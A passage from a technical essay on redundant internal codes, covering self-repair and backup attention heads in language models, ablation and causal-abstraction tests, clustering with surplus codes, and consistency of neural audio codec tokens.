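Now suppose $B$ is normally inactive and switches on only when we remove $A$. Philosophers call this preemption, as when one rock breaks a bottle that another would have broken a moment later. The table compares such a backup with a parallel carrier.

| Test | $Y$ if $A$ and $B$ are parallel carriers | $Y$ if $B$ is a backup for $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $A$ | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $B$ | 1 | 1 |
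| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove $A$ and hold $B$ at its normal value | 1 | 0 |
| Activate $B$ on an input where neither is active | 1 | 1 |

$Y$ differs between the two cases only when we remove $A$ and hold $B$ at its normal value (1 for a parallel carrier, 0 for a backup). We could also tell the cases apart by recording $B$'s activity, since a backup switches on when we remove $A$.

According to Mueller, ordinary ablation would reveal $A$ but not $B$, which we could find only after removing $A$. This is right if the backup is incomplete, but if it is perfect, as in the table, removing $A$ doesn't change $Y$, so ablation doesn't reveal $A$ either. Shapley values don't help, because they give $B$ a share of one half even though it does nothing in normal operation.

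Mueller also recommends activating units on inputs where they are normally inactive. This would identify both $A$ and $B$ as possible causes of $Y$, but we would still need to check which is active in normal operation.

### Self-repair in language models

The known examples in language models look more like backups than components doing the same job in parallel. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Their outputs add up to a running total that determines a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A component's direct effect is the part of a logit that comes straight from its output. If we ablate the component and the logit falls by less than the direct effect, something later in the network has compensated.

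Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

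Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, might cause them. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

Some of the compensation in the 7-billion-parameter model happened without a backup, because later MLPs often lower the logit of the most likely token and lower it less when an earlier attention layer stops raising it. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP cancels 0.7 of that. If we ablate the attention layer, the cancellation stops too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the usual measure, 70% of the effect has been repaired, although no other component has taken over. Compensation matched the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance, but almost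 all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, in models of several sizes and families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the ablation improved the prediction.

They attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the running total before the model calculates the logits. For a head with no other components after it, the change in the logit is

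$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the direct effect. Ablation often makes the running total smaller, so LayerNorm divides by less and increases all the remaining contributions. For example, if the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

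So we can't read the amount of redundancy directly from a self-repair score. To show that a particular head is a backup, we have to ablate it together with the original head and check that the loss is greater than the sum of the losses from ablating each head alone.

### Searching for groups

If we don't know which units belong together, the number of possible groups makes it hard to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents has over two billion pairs, so we need similarity measures to choose candidates first. If we tested every pair of heads in GPT-2 small at the 5% significance level, we would also expect about 500 false positives even if no pair had a joint effect.

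As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search. We remove the unit with the largest effect, test the remaining units again, and repeat. Finding a group of $k$ units among $n$ takes roughly $kn$ tests. This should work for a head with an incomplete backup, because the backup's effect appears once the head is removed. If parallel units can fully replace one another, removing any one of them has no effect in the first round, so the search has no useful starting point.

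We can avoid this by ablating all the candidates and then restoring them one at a time. Restoring either $A$ or $B$ brings back the effect, so we find both. This search misses units that work only in combination, but we can easily find those by ablating units one at a time, so it is worth doing both searches.

Another option is to ablate random groups. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this to test whether a language model's recovery from corrupted text depends on particular attention heads. Each layer has eight heads, and the paper ablates three random sets each of four, six and eight heads. That covers at most seven of the 255 possible groups in each layer.

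Testing only a few sets of heads makes it easy to miss a redundant pair. A random set of four of the eight heads contains any given pair only 21% of the time, so three such sets will all miss it about half the time. Three sets of six will all miss it about 10% of the time. Ablating all eight heads always removes the pair but doesn't show which two heads form it. Because the procedure ablates one layer at a time, it also can't remove a head together with a backup in a later layer.

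Large groups produce another kind of false positive, because any group that contains both $A$ and $B$ will pass a joint ablation test, however many irrelevant units it includes. We can remove the irrelevant units by restoring the group's members one at a time and dropping those that don't bring back any of the lost behavior. Ablating many units may also damage the model generally, so we should ablate random groups of the same size for comparison and check performance on an unrelated task.

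### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction can more precisely describe several internal states that do the same job. It compares a neural network with a simpler algorithm by mapping each relevant network state to an algorithm state, and this map can be many-to-one. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, a 2023 paper on learning such maps, every network output above 0 corresponds to the single value "true".

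The two systems also have to match when we intervene. If $L$ is the network, $H$ the algorithm and $\tau$ the map between their states, the condition is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. If several network states correspond to one value in the algorithm, setting the network to any of them must give the same result at the algorithm's level.

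Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small network that compares pairs of inputs. For the first pair, it has two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1).$$

If the inputs are 0 or 1, equal inputs give $(0,0)$, while unequal inputs give $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The algorithm's only variable here records whether the inputs are equal, so both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ correspond to "different". The next layer uses only the sum $h_1+h_2$, so replacing $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$ changes nothing later in the network, as the condition requires.

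In a generator, the map might send both codes $c_1$ and $c_2$ to "water". The condition then requires both codes to produce "water", but their pronunciations can differ. To claim that the pronunciations also match, we would need an algorithm that includes pronunciation.

Parallel carriers are harder to test this way. We want to group $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as "on", but researchers usually test a map with interchange interventions, which copy internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. If $A$ and $B$ are always active together, the copied values are always $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$. The test can show that the pair carries the information, but we have to ablate the units separately to show that either one is enough.

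### Which maps should we allow?

Information in a neural network is often spread over many neurons, so researchers may transform the activations before matching them to an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search learns this transformation, usually a rotation, by training it to make interchange interventions succeed. This avoids testing every group of neurons separately, but a flexible enough transformation can make almost any algorithm appear to match the network.

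*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow any invertible transformation, we can align any network with any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different hidden states and that, for every possible output, each layer has a hidden state that leads to it. Each hidden state therefore identifies its input, so a suitable transformation can compute the algorithm's variable from that state and select a new hidden state that leads to the required output.

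They also tested this on untrained language models. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The untrained models couldn't do the task, but interchange interventions with a learned nonlinear transformation matched the algorithm 100% of the time. The transformation must therefore have done most of the computation.

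Geiger and colleagues reply that such a network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the transformation lets us control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such match is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs, and an arbitrary transformation is unlikely to do so. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the match no longer held.

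This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it implies that successful interventions alone are weak evidence about how a network normally works. The choice of test data also matters, because the learned transformations did work on new sentences that used familiar names.

Another reply is to allow only linear transformations. In the 2025 experiments, these came close to a perfect match only after a language model was fully trained, so they distinguished trained from untrained models. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear transformations can also mislead. Suppose one direction in the activations separates male from female subjects and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear transformation can combine the two, so that copying the combined value from a sentence about a woman makes a plural verb more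 likely. In the language model Pythia-1B, they trained a transformation that made gender appear to control verb number, although English has no such rule.

Their other main example is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where they found a two-dimensional part of the activations that seemed to record whether to carry a one. Changing it could turn the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. But when they removed it, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy was 99.12% ± 0.13 when they removed random two-dimensional parts instead.

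Sutter and colleagues conclude that this part of the activations is sufficient to control the answer but not necessary for addition. They acknowledge that self-repair could also explain the small drop. A parallel carrier would give the same result, since the model could still read the carry elsewhere. The drop was slightly larger than expected from the random removals, so the model may make some use of this part.

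### What each test allows us to claim

To test whether a code is sufficient for a category, we generate from it with many different noise values and count how often the output belongs to that category. In Beguš's five-word network, for example, $c_5$ was almost sufficient for "rag", at least at the exaggerated value used in that test. To test a hidden unit, we remove its possible substitutes and activate it. If the effect appears, the unit can produce it, but the carry example shows that the model may not normally depend on that unit.

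To show that a set of codes or units is necessary, we have to ablate all its members together. The codes $c_3$ and $c_4$ appear to be necessary for "water" as a set, because none of the other codes produced it, but neither is necessary alone. The set should be as small as possible, since adding irrelevant codes to a necessary set gives another necessary set. For hidden units, the claim also depends on the inputs and on the values we substitute. If removing a set has no effect, we can conclude only that the set isn't necessary under those conditions, because other units may have compensated for its removal.

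Interchangeability is a stronger claim than sufficiency. Two codes must also pass the swap test at the level of detail we care about. For hidden units, we also need to test a wide range of inputs. Mueller gives the example of one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make the name of a country more likely. The two could seem interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries, but a question about rivers or elections might show that they respond differently.

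## Choosing between a one-to-one code and a redundant one

The tests so far apply to a trained model, but a designer has to choose the number of codes before training, often without knowing how many categories the data contain.

If the number of clusters has to be guessed, a guess that is too high is easier to correct than one that is too low. *Dual Adversarial Auto-Encoders for Clustering* (2020) shows sample images from both cases on MNIST. With seven clusters for the ten digits, the model grouped 4s with 9s and 3s with 7s. With twelve, it separated 7s with a crossbar from 7s without one, and fat 0s from thin 0s. We can merge the two clusters of 7s later by giving them the same label, but we can't tell from the seven-way code whether an image was a 4 or a 9.

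### More clusters than digits

*Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) measures how much it can help to have more clusters than categories. Its encoder assigns each image to a cluster and describes its style with continuous variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from both. Discriminators push the cluster assignments and style variables towards chosen distributions. After training on MNIST without labels, the model misclassified 9.55% (± 2.05) of test images with 16 clusters and 4.10% (± 1.13) with 30.

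The labelling rule was close to a majority rule, but each cluster took the label of the single validation image that the encoder placed there with the most confidence. One odd image could therefore mislabel a whole cluster. The labels came from validation images and the errors were measured on test images, so the improvement doesn't come from using the scored outputs to name the codes.

More clusters can reduce labeling errors. Suppose one cluster contains 60 4s and 40 9s. If we name it "4", we make 40 errors. If we instead split it into a cluster with 48 4s and two 9s and another with 12 4s and 38 9s, we can name the second cluster "9", and the errors fall to 14. A random split would leave both halves with more 4s than 9s, so we would still make 40 errors. The extra clusters help only if the split follows some property related to the digit.

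Sixteen clusters also don't divide evenly among ten digits. If the clusters were equally common and the digits were too, each digit would fill 1.6 clusters, and at least 15% of the images would be mislabeled. With 30 clusters, each digit could fill exactly three. The measured error was only 9.55%, so the 16 clusters can't have been equally common, but the mismatch may still have contributed to the error.

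Some of the 16 clusters captured style, even though the model had separate variables for it. Tilted 1s and 6s were in different clusters from upright ones, and 2s with a loop were in a different cluster from 2s without one. Separate clusters are useful if we want to control a digit's style through its code, but not if we want the code to represent only the digit.

If we know the number of categories, we may not need extra codes. *Adversarially Learned Mixture Model* (2018) reports an error of 2.86% (± 0.46) over five trials with only ten components. A few labels also help. The adversarial autoencoder had an error of 1.90% when it was trained with 100 labelled images. These results show that a low error doesn't require redundancy, but they don't show that ten codes are better than 30, because the models differ in more than the number of codes.

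### Labelling and prediction costs

Surplus codes make the code table longer, and the names in it become less reliable if we can't label more outputs. With 1,000 labeled outputs, we have 100 per code if there are ten codes, but only ten per code if there are a hundred. If a code produces "water" 60% of the time and "oily" otherwise, "water" falls short of a majority about 3% of the time with 100 samples and about 37% of the time with ten.

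Redundancy is also a drawback when we train a second model to predict the codes, as most speech generators do. As with the duplicated speech units, no model can predict a random choice between exact duplicates.

Removing all redundancy can also make the codes harder for a second model to learn. The essay *Generative modelling in latent space* describes a three-way trade-off between the number of bits, the quality of the reconstruction and how easily a second model can learn the codes. Entropy coding, for example, shortens a file without losing information by giving frequent patterns shorter descriptions. But a small change in the signal can change much of the compressed file, which makes the result harder to model. A second model benefits from regularities that let it predict one code from another, but not from an arbitrary choice between codes whose outputs sound the same.

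### Measuring inconsistency in audio tokens

Neural audio codecs provide the best measurements of this drawback. A codec's encoder turns a recording into one vector per short frame. The codec then converts each vector into tokens by residual vector quantisation, in which the first codebook supplies the entry closest to the vector, the second supplies the entry closest to what remains, and so on. A decoder turns the tokens back into sound. Because it decodes a frame's tokens together, the latent code for a stretch of sound is the whole grid of tokens, and two grids are alternative codes if they decode to the same sound.

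Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, tested whether a codec gives the same audio the same tokens. They encoded a 0.2-second segment on its own and as part of its full recording, then counted the matches:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[q_i(Z^{\text{slice}}_t)=q_i(Z_t)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames, $N$ is the number of codebooks, and $q_i$ gives the token from codebook $i$. $Z_t$ is the vector for frame $t$ with its surroundings, and $Z^{\text{slice}}_t$ is the vector for the same frame without them. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. With 50 frames per second and eight codebooks, a segment has 80 tokens, so a consistency of 71% means about 57 of them match.

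The table includes two existing codecs, EnCodec and FunCodec, and the codec that Liu and colleagues trained to be consistent. ViSQOL and PESQ are automatic estimates of how good the reconstructed speech sounds, and higher scores are better.

| Codec | Bitrate | Codebooks | Consistency | First three codebooks | ViSQOL | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 4.5 kbps | 6 | 47.43% | 61.49% | 4.25 | 2.41 |
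| EnCodec | 6 kbps | 8 | 40.46% | 61.49% | 4.35 | 2.73 |
| FunCodec | 4 kbps | 8 | 6.86% | 16.39% | 4.47 | 3.26 |
| FunCodec | 8 kbps | 16 | 3.58% | 15.49% | 4.57 | 3.62 |
| Trained for consistency | 4 kbps | 8 | 71.03% | 88.82% | 4.45 | 3.25 |
| Trained for consistency | 8 kbps | 16 | 56.32% | 90.66% | 4.64 | 3.59 |

FunCodec had much better reconstruction scores than EnCodec but was far less consistent. At 8 kbps, only about six of its 160 tokens matched. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a sound has a stable code.

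The consistency scores of 47.43%, 3.58% and 71.03% aren't directly comparable because the codecs use six, 16 and eight codebooks respectively. Later codebooks are less consistent, with EnCodec's falling from 74.66% for the first to 17.89% for the eighth, so adding more lowers the average. With eight codebooks each, EnCodec averages 40.46%, FunCodec 6.86% and the new codec 71.03%, though the codecs also differ in their training data and EnCodec uses a higher sampling rate.

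Liu and colleagues suggest that later codebooks are less consistent because they hold fragile acoustic detail, while the first ones hold content closer to text. Residual quantisation would cause some decline in consistency anyway, because changing the first token also changes the remainder passed to the second codebook, so one mismatch tends to cause others.

The test is demanding because the encoder's convolutional layers combine information from 2,718 audio samples, or 170 milliseconds at 16 kHz. In a 200-millisecond segment, nearly every frame is close enough to an edge for the missing audio beyond it to affect the frame.

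Liu and colleagues say that people would find it hard to distinguish the audio reconstructed from the two grids. Which grid the encoder produces still depends on the surrounding audio, and a language model could learn some of this dependence. But if the encoder also looks ahead, the right token depends partly on sound that the language model hasn't generated yet.

### Training a codec to be consistent

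One remedy is to encode every frame separately, which removes the influence of the surroundings. Liu and colleagues rejected this because it makes compression less efficient and the reconstructed audio worse. They kept the encoder's wide view and added two losses instead. The first compares a segment's vectors with and without its surroundings:

$$L_{\text{slice}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{MSE}(Z^{\text{slice}}_t,Z_t),$$

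where MSE is the mean squared error. The second slightly changes the phase of the recording, which people can barely hear, and compares the vectors before and after:

$$L_{\text{phase}}=\text{MSE}(Z^{\text{phase}},Z).$$

In practice, they combined the two by comparing the vectors of the isolated segment directly with those of the phase-shifted recording. An encoder could minimise this loss by giving every sound the same vector, but the codec would reconstruct nothing, so the ordinary reconstruction losses prevent it. The losses don't guarantee identical tokens, because two vectors can be very close and still fall on opposite sides of the boundary between two codebook entries.

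To test whether consistency helps a second model, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained VALL-E, a text-to-speech model, on the tokens. They transcribed the generated speech with a speech recogniser and calculated the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the intended text. The figures below are for models trained on 960 hours of speech and come from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Speech Tokens*.

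| Losses added | Consistency | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.31% | 8.51% |
| Phase only | 6.92% | 7.03% |
| Slice only | 73.93% | 4.12% |
| Both | 74.31% | 3.51% |

The slice loss produced nearly all of the gain in consistency and most of the fall in errors. The phase loss barely changed the consistency score, but it reduced the error rate by 1.5 points on its own. It may have made the tokens stable against changes that the segment test doesn't measure, or improved them in some other way. So we can't attribute the whole fall in errors to the consistency reported in this table.

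With 44,000 hours of training speech, the word error rate fell from 5.11% to 3.13%. The 2024 version reported a larger fall, from 5.09% to 1.37%. The error rate for real recordings also differs between the versions (1.37% in 2024 and 2.13% in 2025), so the evaluation must have changed, and the later figures are the ones to use. The error rate also fell with another language model, UniAudio (5.90% to 2.39%), and when Liu and colleagues added the losses to EnCodec (9.02% to 5.13%).

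The 2024 version also compares the consistency losses with simply using fewer codebooks. Without the losses, going from eight codebooks to four cut the word error rate from 4.73% to 1.93%. Keeping all eight and adding the losses cut it to 1.84%. But using fewer codebooks lost detail about the voice, and similarity to the target speaker fell from 76.95% to 69.86%. With all eight codebooks and the losses, it rose to 83.71%.

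### Did consistency reduce the quality?

The consistency losses lowered the automatic scores very little. At 4 kbps, the codec without the losses scored 4.47 on ViSQOL and 3.26 on PESQ in an early test on 1,000 samples, while the final codec scored 4.45 and 3.25. At 8 kbps, the consistent codec scored 0.07 higher than FunCodec on ViSQOL and 0.03 lower on PESQ.

This depends on choosing changes that people can't hear. When Liu and colleagues used white noise instead of phase changes, PESQ fell to 3.17, ViSQOL to 4.26, and consistency also fell. They attribute the drops to the small size of their codec, which made such large changes hard to handle. A consistency loss requires the designer to decide which differences don't matter, and a poor decision can damage the code.

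Later work suggests that codes that are better for prediction needn't sound worse, but it's less clear about why they are better. Wu, Lahoti and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Codec-LM Co-design for Neural Codec Language Models*, returned to encoding each frame separately and report that this improved both the language model's predictions and the generated speech. Combined with longer frames and a way of choosing the number of codebooks, it also improved audio quality over their baseline. So encoding frames without their surroundings may be more practical than the 2024 study suggested, at least in a system designed around it.

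Chung, Chen and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Codec*, describe another source of redundancy. If a speaker says "hello" twice, small differences in pitch, timing and breath can lead to different tokens, because codecs are trained to reproduce such details. These token sequences are variants within a category, whereas the two encodings of a single segment represent identical audio. To address this, they train the codec to produce tokens that a frozen language model can predict, or that give the model internal states similar to those for the matching text.

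The language model's reported perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict, fell from 159,768 to 4,617. Guessing uniformly among the codec's 20,480 tokens would give a perplexity of 20,480, so the model trained on the original codec was far worse than a uniform guess and had apparently learned very little about the audio tokens. The model trained on the new codec also had a head start, because its token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the language model) had already been trained with the codec. In a test of whether the model scores natural recordings above altered ones, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 61.6%, but it was only 50.7% when the embeddings started from random values. Much of the gain may therefore come from the embeddings rather than from better tokens.

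Speech quality in Chung and colleagues' codec barely changed, with PESQ going from 2.094 to 2.102, while music quality fell slightly, from 2.195 to 2.175. All the new versions also had extra reconstruction training, and the ablation has no version with that training alone. The extra training could therefore have offset a small loss in quality from the new objectives.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Speech Codecs*, test a prediction loss more cleanly. They trained a small network alongside the codec to predict each next token, and adjusted the codec to make the tokens easier to predict. This change alone reduced the word error rate of a text-to-speech model from 4.7% to 3.4%, while the codec's PESQ went from 3.50 to 3.51. When they also reduced the number of tokens per second, especially in the first codebook, the word error rate fell to 2.3% and PESQ rose to 3.53.

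This supports the finding that a codec can become easier to model without losing quality, but it doesn't show that each sound now has fewer codes. Yang and colleagues point out that their token frequencies became more like those of words in text, and interpret this as reduced redundancy. But if every word in a text had two spellings and writers chose between them at random, each frequency would halve and the number of spellings would double, leaving the overall pattern almost unchanged. A count of matching tokens, like the one in the segment test, would be better evidence.

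### Comparing the choices

A designer who wants less redundancy can use fewer codes, learn the code probabilities, add a consistency loss, or train with extra codes and merge them afterwards.

| Choice | When it suits | Main risk | Result that would show it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer codes | We know the categories, and they are about equally common | Different categories end up sharing a code | Codes become more mixed on held-out labels, or the output loses detail we need |
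| Learned code probabilities | We roughly know the number of categories, but their frequencies are unequal | Codes follow another property, such as angle, or rare categories lose their codes | Each category still has as many codes, or the codes become more mixed |
| Consistency loss | We can make pairs of inputs that should have the same code | The encoder drops differences that matter | Consistency rises, but the output gets worse or the second model doesn't improve |
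| Surplus codes, merged afterwards | We don't know the number of categories, and we can label enough outputs | Labelling costs too much, or we merge variants we needed | The surplus codes don't separate more categories, or the merged code loses a property we need |

The right choice depends on whether we can undo it. We can reverse a merge of redundant codes if we kept the originals, but if the encoder never recorded a distinction, we would have to retrain the encoder to capture it. This is a reason to prefer a redundant code when we aren't sure which distinctions we'll need.

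That reason is weaker if the codes will be used to train a second model. The second model has to learn every distinction, including those we plan to ignore, so it may be worth reducing the redundancy first. A consistency loss is most attractive when we can generate the pairs automatically, as with segments of a recording. It is harder to use when each pair should be two people saying the same word, because finding those pairs already requires labels.

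### A corpus with an unknown number of words

Suppose we have 20,000 unlabelled recordings of single words and want a generator whose codes we can read as words. We label 500 recordings at random and find 210 different words, of which 120 appear once and 40 appear twice. The words that appear once suggest that about 120/500, or 24%, of the corpus consists of words we haven't seen yet. Chao's estimator, which gives an approximate lower limit on the total, puts it at

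$$210+\frac{120^2}{2\times40}=390\text{ words}.$$

Even if there were exactly 390 words, 390 equally likely codes would be too few. Each code would produce about 0.26% of the outputs, so a word with fewer than about 51 recordings would have to share its code with others. Giving separate codes to words with as few as 20 recordings, or 0.1% of the corpus, would require at least 1,000 codes. A word that makes up 5% of the corpus would then have about 50 codes.

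I would therefore start with 1,000 one-hot codes and merge them after training. Learned probabilities could reduce the number of codes for common words, but the Elastic-InfoGAN experiments had at most 40 classes, so we would be using the method far outside the tested range. A consistency loss could make the codes stable against small changes to one recording, but it wouldn't train the model to assign the same code when two speakers say the same word.

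After training, we generate 30 recordings from each code at the values used in training. A speech recogniser transcribes all 30,000, and people check a random sample of the transcriptions. We use 15 recordings per code to choose its name and the other 15 to test that name. We name a code only if one word makes up at least 80% of the first set. We then group the codes with the same name but keep their original numbers, in case they turn out to represent different pronunciations.

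Suppose 700 codes get names, covering 260 words, and 300 don't. If the unnamed codes mostly produce words with fewer than 20 recordings, more codes may help. If they produce mixtures of common words, those words already had enough codes, so the number of codes probably isn't the problem, and we should change the training instead.

We should also train a second generator with 500 codes. If its codes are no more mixed on held-out recordings and it covers as many words, the other 500 codes only added labelling work. If we plan to train a language model on the codes, we should train one on the merged codes and one on the original codes, then compare the word error rates and voices of the speech they produce. We shouldn't compare their prediction losses, because merging makes the codes easier to predict even when it removes information we wanted to keep.
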